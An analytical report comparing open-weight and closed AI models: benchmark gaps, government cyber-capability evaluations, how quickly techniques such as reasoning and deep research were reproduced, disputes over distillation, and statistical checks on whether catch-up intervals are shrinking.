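*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Tom's Hardware, late November) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, a gap of 18 points. In June the gap was 9 points, with GLM-5.2 at 51 and the leading closed model at 60. The two gaps are not directly comparable because Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between. The article also suggests that the lag of Chinese models could grow to nine months as the United States tightens access to chips and closed companies guard against distillation. In September, Mozilla had put the lag of open-weight models at three to six months. The nine-month figure is a projection,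 and nobody has measured a lag that long on this index since 2024.

### Cyber tasks

AISI used two kinds of test in July 2026. The first was a set of 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, from tasks a data analyst might solve to tasks that need more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second was a set of simulated networks that an agent must break into unaided. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across about 20 computers and would take a human expert around 20 hours.

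On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed similarly to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed similarly to Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI regards this result as weaker evidence because it comes from few networks, and because an agent that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan.

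AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months, so the gap on its tests has narrowed. But in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has recorded, and AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon open models would match them. CAISI also placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 in cyber tasks, and because it used different tests from AISI, this is good support for the four-month figure.

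Three months later, Epoch AI had a cyber-only version of its index. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 was the best open model on it, matching the closed frontier's score from six to seven months earlier. This lag is longer than the one AISI found for GLM-5.3's predecessor on short tasks. The April jumps may explain the difference, or it may come from the tests.

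The measured gap between open and closed models can depend greatly on the test, as GLM-5.3's launch results show. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding weaknesses in software, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, where the model must turn a weakness into a working attack, the reported scores were 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5.

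### Why the studies disagree

GLM-5.2 is the best model for comparing the methods, because so many evaluators tested it within weeks of its release.

| Measurement of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matched or passed | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's claim, standard coding benchmarks | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 at most |
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
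| CAISI, cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| SemiAnalysis, agent tests | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 |

The lag is shortest by the developer's own claim and longest on the test with the longest tasks. Evaluators' estimates differ from each other by more than most of the changes over time that they report, so only repeated measurements with one method can show a trend.

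Those measurements still disagree about direction, partly because they start from different models. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. On the Artificial Analysis index, the gap was the widest on record at V3 and has narrowed since, while in the count of thresholds on 17 benchmarks it was the narrowest on record at R1 and has widened since. Between the two releases, open developers acquired reasoning, which the Artificial Analysis index rewards heavily. Epoch AI had found that o1 led the best downloadable model by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, and by the companies' own figures R1 reduced that lead to about four.

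The measured gap also depends on the mix of tests. Coding, where open models have gained most, strongly influences some indices, and Dborin found that the narrowing largely disappeared when he gave all 18 measures equal weight. The evidence for a widening gap is strongest on private benchmarks, which are the hardest for developers to train towards but also the ones where faulty hosting is most likely to lower open models' scores.

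These methods count a closed model only once its developer releases it or lets outsiders test it. Epoch AI notes that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models, so the true gap may be larger than its estimate. According to SemiAnalysis, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, as long as most of the lags measured in 2026. Claude Fable 5's delay was about 114 days if, as SemiAnalysis assumes, Anthropic finished training the underlying model in mid-February. Adding that delay would roughly double GLM-5.2's lag on the Artificial Analysis index. It would not by itself make the gap look wider than in 2023, because GPT-4's delay was longer.

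## Why some techniques are copied faster than others

Open developers reproduce some techniques much faster than others, which a model's overall lag does not show. They matched o1-preview's launch scores in 4.3 months but took nine months to pass OpenAI's deep research on BrowseComp. The cause may be how much the original company published, how few resources others needed to add the technique to a model they already had, whether they could train on the original model's outputs, or whether they knew the technique worked.

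Of the four causes, cost best explains the time to a first working version. None of them alone explains the time to a score match, and seven cases are too few to separate their effects statistically.

| Technique | What the originator disclosed | What a first open copy needed | Months to a score match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat models | Method in detail, but not ChatGPT's data | Fine-tuning for under $600 | 8 to 12 |
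| Image input (GPT-4) | Demonstrations and scores | A small adapter | 16 to 18 from the announcement |
| Long context windows | Length of the window | A short round of further training | 6 to 8, by usable length |
| Function calling | The complete interface | Fine-tuning | 6 to 8 |
| Reasoning | General approach and a few samples | Further training of an existing model | 4.3 |
| Computer use | The interface and general approach | Training on screenshots | 3 for Claude, 7 to 8 for Operator |
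| Deep research | General approach | A scaffold | 7.5 to 9 |

### How much the originator published

Techniques published in more detail were not always copied faster. DeepMind described Flamingo's architecture in detail, but the closest copy took almost 16 months and matched only some of its scores. OpenAI kept most of o1's training secret, yet DeepSeek matched it in 4.3 months. Among chat models, Alpaca appeared a year after OpenAI published InstructGPT's method in March 2022.

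OpenAI documented its function calling interface in full, so outsiders knew exactly what output a model had to produce, and ToolLLaMA reproduced the capability within two months. But researchers had already published ReAct and Toolformer, so outsiders also had those papers to work from.

The work that other groups had already published mattered more. In his study for Rethink Priorities, Cottier describes a "diffusion cascade", in which datasets, smaller models, software tools and descriptions of methods spread first and help others reproduce a model that its developer never released. Meta, for example, trained OPT-175B partly with Megatron-LM, open code from Nvidia. The seven techniques follow the same pattern. LLaVA's developers joined two networks that anyone could download, and DeepSeek had published its GRPO algorithm seven months before o1 was released.

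Once an open developer publishes a method, others can follow quickly. Open-Reasoner-Zero came out a month after R1. In November 2025 Nathan Lambert, first author of the Tülu 3 paper, estimated that many Chinese companies had taken only six months to roughly match the best open models (quoted in Willison, 2025). Some had started building such models only after DeepSeek's success. They had DeepSeek's weights as well as its papers, so their speed doesn't show that papers alone are enough.

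### Cheap add-ons, large training runs and environments

The quickest copies needed no new pretraining. Hugging Face built a scaffold, LLaVA added an adapter, and a short period of further training lengthened Llama 2's context window. Computer use is the exception. CogAgent needed training on screenshots but still came out ten months before Anthropic's system. Low cost can explain why a copy came quickly, but not why an open developer was first.

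A cheap technique can still take a long time to match. Tuning a chat model cost very little, but open models took 8 to 12 months to equal GPT-3.5 Turbo because imitation could not make up for a weak base model. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al.) documented this limit of imitation.

Cottier judged the cost of computing to be the main obstacle to building a model like GPT-3, followed by expertise. He estimated that a typical project spent 16 times as much on computing as on salaries, with a 90% interval of 3 to 81. Skill and money could partly replace each other. With about $2 million for computing, a team would have needed people and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. With about $10 million, it could have afforded more failures, and four people with two years of relevant experience between them would have been enough. Cottier ranked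 free computing from sponsors as the second-largest factor speeding up reproduction. The cloud company CoreWeave gave computing to EleutherAI, and French research agencies provided €3 million of it for BLOOM.

The gap in resources has since become much larger in dollars. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), calculates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. Followers might make up for this with better ideas, he writes, since scarcity gives them a reason to try risky methods that save computing, but rich companies can test more ideas and pay more for researchers. Some innovations, such as the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, also bring larger gains in larger training runs. Even a follower that understood a new technique on launch day would need perhaps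 three months for a new training run, and the leaders would keep advancing in that time.

R1 is the best counterexample. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train it, against a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, so DeepSeek may have matched o1 with a tenth of the compute. Ho regards reasoning as unusual because it improved efficiency far more than most innovations do. He concludes that followers probably cannot fully overcome a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

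Recent events give some support to both sides. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasted his estimate with a model that Moonshot AI released ten weeks later, which rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. But general benchmarks do not test Amodei's claim about cyber capabilities, and the gap of six to seven months that Epoch AI measured in cyber tasks in October is consistent with it.

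For agents, the main expense may be environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can practise and a program can score the result. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) argues that training now depends heavily on them. Developers can build many programming tasks from public code, but tasks in accounting, law or healthcare need more private data. The leading American companies pay large sums for new environments, and followers, often in China, buy them later at a steep discount. On this account, part of the interval before open reproduction is the time it takes for prices to fall.

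The need for elaborate environments would explain why Operator and OpenAI's deep research took seven to nine months to match while reasoning took 4.3, since a program can check a mathematical answer without a simulated workplace. Function calling does not fit this explanation, because it took six to eight months without elaborate environments. Claude's first computer-use system does not fit either. ByteDance matched it in three months, but it was much weaker than Operator and so easier to match. An interval depends on how good the first version was as well as on how hard the technique is to build.

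Lambert adds that followers can keep up on a benchmark if someone can build an environment that resembles it. This would raise their scores more than their general ability. He finds open models less robust in use. In long sessions, for instance, he has to clear an agent's context more often, which agrees with the measurements of usable context length. He expects open models to struggle most with professional tasks such as accounting, but says there is very little evidence about these yet.

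### Copying closed models' outputs

Distillation helped with several techniques. Alpaca, LLaVA, ToolLLaMA and OpenCUA all report training on text from closed models. NexusRaven and Open-Reasoner-Zero did not need distillation, and it had little to do with longer context windows.

Its effect also varies by ability. DeepSeek trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on R1's outputs, and Ho uses the results to estimate how much computing this can save. The scores are percentages.

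| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |

The 7-billion-parameter model lost less than 5 points on MATH but more than 22 on the science questions of GPQA. Judged on MATH alone, distillation can cut the pretraining needed by a factor of a hundred or more. Ho thinks the saving is only several-fold across a broad range of abilities, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it. A follower probably still has to run its own reinforcement learning, because a model that acts in many environments has to learn from its own mistakes.

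The public dispute is about distillation that breaks a company's terms. OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after R1 came out in January 2025. In a memo sent to the US House committee on China on 12 February 2026, it accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories and of using new methods to evade OpenAI's defences, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026).

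In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it reported that the companies had gained access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

The number of exchanges matters less than the amount of text. Ho, following Lambert, assumes about 10,000 tokens per exchange, which gives the following totals.

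| Company | Exchanges alleged | Approximate tokens | Abilities targeted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 34 billion | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion | Coding, tool use |

DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into smaller models, so the 1.5 billion tokens it allegedly collected from Claude could not account for a whole model's ability. Those tokens may have been more useful than their number suggests, because DeepSeek allegedly had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, and grades are short but useful. It also allegedly asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which would partly get around a company's decision to hide the original reasoning. Lambert thought the amount of data MiniMax allegedly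 collected could meaningfully improve post-training.

DeepSeek answered part of the charge about its earlier models in its R1 paper. It acknowledged that the web pages used to pretrain the base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. It said it had not deliberately added OpenAI's outputs in the last phase of pretraining. This account predates Anthropic's accusations and does not address them.

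Some of DeepSeek's critics have claimed more than the evidence supports. Mahmood, a witness at a congressional hearing in April 2026, stated as fact that DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack. He pointed to its published use of external data, but that does not show that the data came from OpenAI.

Anthropic attributed the accounts to the three companies from internet addresses, request records and, in some cases, other companies' observations, but it did not publish the records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. It also gave no dates for Moonshot's campaign, so the campaign may have come before or after Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking passed deep research on BrowseComp. Most importantly, nobody has compared the same training with and without Claude's outputs to test Anthropic's claim that the Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on American models.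 Anthropic also has an interest in this conclusion, because it supports export controls on chips and sells the model that others allegedly copied.

Similar wording is also only weak evidence that one model was trained on another's outputs. Ho describes an analysis of unusually frequent phrases that suggests DeepSeek moved from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's, but he is unsure how much weight to give it. He has also heard the suggestion that Anthropic's models may have learned from DeepSeek's.

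The dispute is partly about what counts as wrongdoing. Lichtenberg (2026) placed Anthropic's charges in a long debate over the line between fraud and standard practice, and Anthropic itself calls distillation a legitimate method that companies routinely use on their own models. In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sided with the companies in a memo. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, he warned that foreign products built through distillation might appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. If he is right about the benchmarks, distillation shortens the time needed to match a model's scores more than the time needed to match its capabilities.

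Lambert thinks the focus on distillation obscures the importance of environments. But distillation can supply part of what an environment needs. Anthropic reported that laboratories also use closed models to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning.

### Knowing that something works

Cottier judged that publicity about GPT-3's abilities did the most to speed up its replication, ahead of sponsored computing and open software tools. He estimated that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and on scaling laws (how performance improves with size), another developer would have taken about six months to build an equally capable model or discover those laws. This is an informed guess, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. If it is right, the papers saved rivals more time than passed between o1-preview and R1.

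Publicity may affect how quickly a technique is copied. OpenAI published the method behind ChatGPT eight months before ChatGPT made it famous, but open copies appeared only three to five months after ChatGPT's release. The effect of publicity is hard to separate from that of a better base model, because Meta released LLaMA, which most of the copies used, in February 2023, soon after ChatGPT. Deep research agents also suggest that publicity matters. Google had been selling one for more than seven weeks when OpenAI launched its own, but Hugging Face started its 24-hour reproduction project in response to OpenAI's launch.

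Ho compares the effect to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed once one had shown that it was possible. His example from biology is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Academics who knew only its general design built RoseTTAFold within seven months. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%. Reasoning models fit the pattern, since several companies followed o1 within months. Ho has also heard, though only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the technique internally within about two weeks.

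Publicity cannot explain the cases where open developers were ahead, such as CogAgent, the first 128,000-token windows and constrained decoding. It also helps only developers with the means to act on it. EleutherAI was convinced of GPT-3's value from the start but had not succeeded in replicating it when Cottier finished his study.

### Imitation in manufacturing

The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms for a 1985 study of how quickly industrial secrets leak. He found that rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a product within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new product worked within about a year. These figures measure how long rivals took to learn about a product, while the intervals for AI techniques run until someone releases a copy.

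*Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System* (Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen, 2021) comes closer with a later survey, which put similar questions to firms in Flanders in 2014. Imitators took 19 months on average from a product's launch, longer than any score match took among the seven techniques. Only 97 firms gave a time, and many found the question hard to answer. The average leaves out products that nobody had yet copied, so it understates the typical wait.

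In the Flemish data, firms whose research decisions had leaked were about 17 percentage points more likely to report imitation, which fits the idea that knowing a rival's research direction helps imitators. Patents, which oblige a firm to publish how its invention works, had no significant effect on leaks. This resembles the weak link between what AI companies publish and how soon others copy them, although patents also let their owners legally stop imitators.

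Other measures give much longer delays. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to track ideas between American firms and found a typical lag of 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. A citation appears only after someone has built on an idea and published the result, usually long after they first heard of it.

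## Whether the intervals have shortened since 2022

Open developers took a median of 10 months to match the leading systems' scores for techniques introduced in 2022 and 2023, and 4.3 months for those introduced in late 2024. No other test shows a drop this large. The two groups contain only four and three techniques, so changing the benchmark for a single technique can remove most of the difference.

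### The combined table

The table gives intervals in months, counted from the day the public could first use each technique. A minus sign means an open version came first. "Over" marks a censored interval, one still running in October 2026, and a dash means no reliable date is known. The open-recipe test has two columns because a recipe for a weak model usually appeared long before one for a model that could compete with the original.

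| Technique | Public access | Working version | Score match | Open recipe | Open recipe, competitive model | Independent rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat models | November 2022 | 3 | 12 | 3 | 24 | Over 46 |
| Function calling | June 2023 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 12 | Over 39 |
| Long context windows | July 2023 | 1 | 7 | 2 | – | – |
| Image input | September 2023 | −5 | 12 | −5 | 14 | 5 |
| Reasoning | September 2024 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 5 | 5 | Over 24 |
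| Computer use | October 2024 | −10 | 3 | 10 | 10 | Over 23 |
| Deep research | December 2024 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 20 | Over 21 |

Three entries are measured from a different starting point. The score match for long context windows is measured from GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, because RULER did not test the earlier Claude models. The score match and the competitive recipe for deep research are measured from OpenAI's agent in February 2025.

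### Earlier and later techniques compared

| Test | Introduced 2022–23 | Median | Introduced late 2024 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working version | −5, 1, 2, 3 | 1.5 | −10, 2, 2.5 | 2 |
| Score match | 7, 8, 12, 12 | 10 | 3, 4.3, 9 | 4.3 |
| Open recipe | −5, 2, 2, 3 | 2 | 3, 5, 10 | 5 |
| Open recipe, competitive model | 12, 14, 24 | 14 | 5, 10, 20 | 10 |
| Independent rerun | 5, over 39, over 46 | Over 39 | Over 21, over 23, over 24 | Over 23 |

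With four values, the median is halfway between the middle two, so the earlier score-match median is (8 + 12)/2 = 10.

The interval to a working open version was already three months or less for every early technique, so it had little room to shorten, and it did not. Open recipes took longer to appear for the later techniques, though recipes for competitive models appeared somewhat sooner.

The fall in the score-match median could be due to chance. The late group contains three of the seven techniques, and there are 35 ways to choose three from seven. When the seven intervals are ranked from shortest to longest, 4 of those 35 choices have a rank sum as low as the late group's or lower. A random split would therefore show at least this much evidence of shortening about 11% of the time.

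### How fragile the score-match trend is

| Change | Median, 2022–23 | Median, late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4.3 |
| Start chat from InstructGPT, January 2022 | 10 | 4.3 |
| Start image input from GPT-4's announcement, March 2023 | 10 | 4.3 |
| Make both of these changes | 13 | 4.3 |
| Accept near ties and partial matches | 7.5 | 3 |
| Leave out any one technique | 8 to 12 | 3.7 to 6.7 |
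| Require computer use to match Operator | 10 | 7 |
| Require reasoning to match on WeirdML | 10 | 9 |

The choice of start dates matters least. InstructGPT became the default model on OpenAI's API on 27 January 2022, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) and Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), both published that day. Counting from then lengthens the chat interval from 12 months to 22, but the median does not change because chat was already one of the two longest intervals. The median rises to 13 months only if image input is also counted from its earlier start date.

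The end date for chat is also fairly secure. A Chatbot Arena table of 16 November 2023, hosted by Hugging Face (2023), put the open model WizardLM-70B 10 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo. On 7 December, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), by LMSYS, the research group that runs the site, put Ai2's Tülu 2 at 1105 and the better version of GPT-3.5 Turbo at 1112. By 22 December, Mixtral led GPT-3.5 Turbo by 1121 to 1117, according to *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), the paper by Mixtral's developers. Tülu 2 had only 2,922 votes, so its score was uncertain by at least six points either way, and it may already have been level with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Counting it as the match would shorten the 12-month interval by a few weeks at most.

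An open model can also catch up with a closed one because the closed one gets worse. LMSYS noticed a small, unexplained drop in performance in the newest version of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The choice of system and benchmark matters far more. If open developers have to match Operator rather than Anthropic's first computer-use system, the computer-use interval is seven months instead of three, and the median for the later period rises from 4.3 to 7 months.

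The interval for reasoning is the most sensitive to the choice of benchmark. R1 matched o1-preview on mathematics and science questions, but *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that eleven months after o1-preview came out, no open model had caught up with it on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai had roughly matched DeepSeek, but none had surpassed it. Using the WeirdML result for reasoning changes the three later intervals to 3, 9 and over 11 months, with a median of 9. This check is stricter on the later group, because no similar test exists for the earlier techniques, and their intervals might lengthen too.

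### How fragile the other trends are

Whether the intervals to a working version have shortened depends on how they are measured. If they run from announcements instead of public access, the earlier median rises to 2.5 months and the later one stays at 2, so the intervals shorten. If agents that depend on a closed model are excluded, Search-R1, with an interval of 3 months, replaces Hugging Face's deep-research agent. The later median then rises to 2.5 months, and the intervals lengthen.

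Looser definitions have a larger effect. They would admit BLIP-2 for image input, Gorilla for function calling and GPT Researcher for deep research, which would make the median 0 months for the earlier period and −10 months for the later one. Leaving out only reasoning would make the later period's median −4 months. Because the choice of definitions can change the result from a small lengthening to a ten-month shortening, this comparison is not evidence of a trend.

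Defining chat more strictly, to require reinforcement learning from human feedback, does not change either early median. StableVicuna would then replace Alpaca, lengthening the interval from three months to five. GameMakers' *オープンソースのチャットAI「StableVicuna」がリリース* (2023) dates StableVicuna's announcement to 28 April 2023. The model arguably passes the open-recipe test too, because Stability AI used public training code and named its datasets, including one with 160,800 human judgements from Anthropic.

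The interval for open recipes still lengthens in every check of this kind. Whichever technique is left out, the earlier median remains 2 months and the later one is between 4 and 7.5 months. If a deep-research recipe has to produce reports, DR Tulu replaces Search-R1 and the later median doubles from 5 to 10 months. However, the early recipes were less ambitious. Alpaca's taught a small model to imitate OpenAI's answers, whereas Open-Reasoner-Zero's reproduced the reinforcement learning itself, so some of the extra time reflects harder techniques rather than slower developers.

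The median interval for competitive recipes fell from 14 months to 10, but only if reasoning is included. Without it, the later median is 15 months. If a recipe must include pretraining, the reasoning interval ends with Olmo 3 Think, at 14 months, and the two medians are equal, but none of the early recipes would meet that condition. Long context has no entry in this column. If that is because no competitive open recipe exists yet, the earlier median rises to 19 months and the fall looks larger.

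### Independent reruns and the Kaplan–Meier method

Most rerun intervals are censored, so an ordinary average is impossible. The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard tool for censored data in medical trials, estimates the share of cases still waiting after t months:

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

The product runs over every time up to t at which at least one interval ended. At each such time, dᵢ is the number of intervals that ended and nᵢ is the number still running just before. A censored interval counts in nᵢ until observation of it ends, so it contributes only its minimum length.

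Six techniques have an entry in the rerun column, and only one has been rerun. A Stanford-led team retrained LLaVA 1.5 after 5 months, which leaves 83% without a rerun. Open-Reasoner-Zero also repeated R1-Zero's result after 5 months, but with different data and a different algorithm. If that counts as a rerun, the share without one is 67%. Both shares are above 50%, so the median interval can't be calculated.

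In this column, 67% of the earlier techniques have not yet been openly reproduced, compared with 100% of the later ones, or 67% if Open-Reasoner-Zero counts as a reproduction. The column is therefore consistent with no change in the intervals. The rerun by Huang and colleagues does not alter this, because it did not involve a chat model.

The same method also reduces the bias from leaving out unfinished intervals. Suppose an analyst had measured the score-match intervals for the late-2024 group at the start of June 2025. Computer use had taken 3 months and reasoning 4.3, while deep research had gone 4 months without a match. The completed intervals would have averaged about 3.7 months, but the average of all three turned out to be 5.4. Kaplan–Meier would have given a median of 4.3, the same as the final median, although with only three cases that agreement is partly luck.

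### Biases in the sample

Every technique in the table has a score match, which suggests selection bias, because a random list would probably include some techniques that nobody had matched. People tend to notice a technique, and to study how it spread, once copies exist. Adding just two techniques that were still unmatched after more than 9 months would raise the late group's median from 4.3 months to 9. The earlier group probably has the same bias, but its techniques have had at least a year longer to be copied, so it is probably missing fewer slow cases.

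Recent techniques have also been available for less time, so a long interval could not yet be measured for them. This matters little for score matches, because the longest took 12 months and even OpenAI's deep research has been available for 20. It matters more for recipes. The competitive chat recipe took 24 months, and a recipe for computer use or deep research that took as long would still be missing in October 2026. The deep research recipe appeared that month, after 20 months, so a count made in September would have recorded its interval as censored.

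Benchmarks also bias the comparison. OpenAI published o1-preview's scores on public tests on the day of its release, and Anthropic and OpenAI did the same for their computer-use and deep-research agents, so developers trying to reproduce them immediately had scores to aim for. The benchmarks used to match scores for the early techniques came out later. Evaluators had to test the original systems in retrospect, and they may never have tested an open model that matched one before the benchmark existed. Missing matches make the early intervals too long, while public targets shorten the late ones, so both exaggerate the fall.

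### Matching a launch score and matching the frontier

By the time an open model matches a closed system's launch score, customers may have something better. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, until February 2024, which gave followers a single target. The lead then changed hands 17 times, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. An interval of 4.3 months is now as long as two to three typical leads.

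This should make recent matches less impressive, but the seven techniques do not show that pattern. When Mixtral matched GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo was rated 1243, which was 122 points above Mixtral and implies that it would win about two-thirds of votes between the two. Qwen2-VL passed GPT-4V when GPT-4o was almost five points ahead of Qwen2-VL on MMMU. GLM-4 9B could use 64,000 tokens well when Gemini 1.5 Pro could use twice as many. Function calling was the only early technique in which the open model was also close to the best closed model of the day.

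Later open reproductions came closer to the best closed systems of their time. R1 matched the full o1, the best reasoning model OpenAI had released at the time. Kimi K2 Thinking scored above both OpenAI's deep research and GPT-5 on BrowseComp, according to Moonshot AI's own figures. ByteDance's UI-TARS matched the best widely available computer-use system until Operator came out two days later.

Two details weaken this evidence. Epoch AI dates the announcement of o3, o1's successor, to 20 December 2024, a month before R1, though OpenAI did not release o3 until April 2025. Kimi K2 Thinking led on one search benchmark but trailed GPT-5 in overall ability, scoring 145.6 to GPT-5's 150.0 on Epoch AI's index.

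### Agreement with the whole-model studies

The whole-model studies can be compared only with the score-match column, since none of them measures recipes or reruns. The intervals in that column have shortened, which agrees with SemiAnalysis's finding that catch-up times are halving and with the shrinking lag on the Artificial Analysis index. But Epoch AI's estimates stayed at three to four months, and the gap measured by counting thresholds on 17 benchmarks has grown since January 2025.

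The later matches in the table took longer, but this does not show that the gap is growing. Open developers matched reasoning and computer use in January 2025, after 4.3 and 3 months; Operator in August, after 7 months; and deep research in November, after 9 months. All four systems came out within five months of each other, so the later matches had to have longer intervals, even if open developers were getting faster.

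### Two readings of the trend

On an optimistic reading, open developers keep catching up faster. The techniques of late 2024 were arguably harder to build than those of 2023, yet open developers matched their scores in less than half the time, and leaving out any single technique does not reverse this. Open developers also started from a smaller gap. Cloutier and colleagues calculated composite scores on which Llama 2 70B began 35.8 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo, while R1 began only 12.1 points behind o1-preview. They describe a cycle in which a leading company jumps ahead and its rivals then work out what it did. If the catch-up time halved again, it would fall from 4.8 months to 2.4.

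They also report that open models' usefulness is catching up with their benchmark scores. In their view, nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. If they are right, an open model that matches a frontier model's scores in 2026 is closer to it in usefulness than one that did so in January 2025.

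The sceptical reading is that open developers have become faster only at reaching published scores. Open recipes for the later techniques took longer to appear, and independent reruns remain almost unknown, so it is doubtful that outsiders now learn how a technique works any sooner. Open models also do worse on private benchmarks, and Epoch AI considers it plausible that this is because they are tuned harder for public ones. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, assumes that the leading Chinese laboratories focus slightly more on benchmarks than the American ones because they want to appear close behind. It says open models are very far behind on WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2.

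The same newsletter calls it naive to explain the Chinese laboratories' success by overfitting alone, because open models also do unexpectedly well on many obscure benchmarks. The competitive recipes also weaken the sceptic's case, since outsiders can inspect their data and code. These recipes came sooner in the later group, though only by four months and partly because of one technique.

The score-match column supports the optimist's claim that intervals shortened between 2023 and early 2025, though the WeirdML result reduces the difference to only a month. The column can't show that intervals keep getting shorter, because it compares only two groups of techniques. Showing a continuing trend would require at least a third group, introduced after deep research but long enough ago for open reproductions to have appeared.
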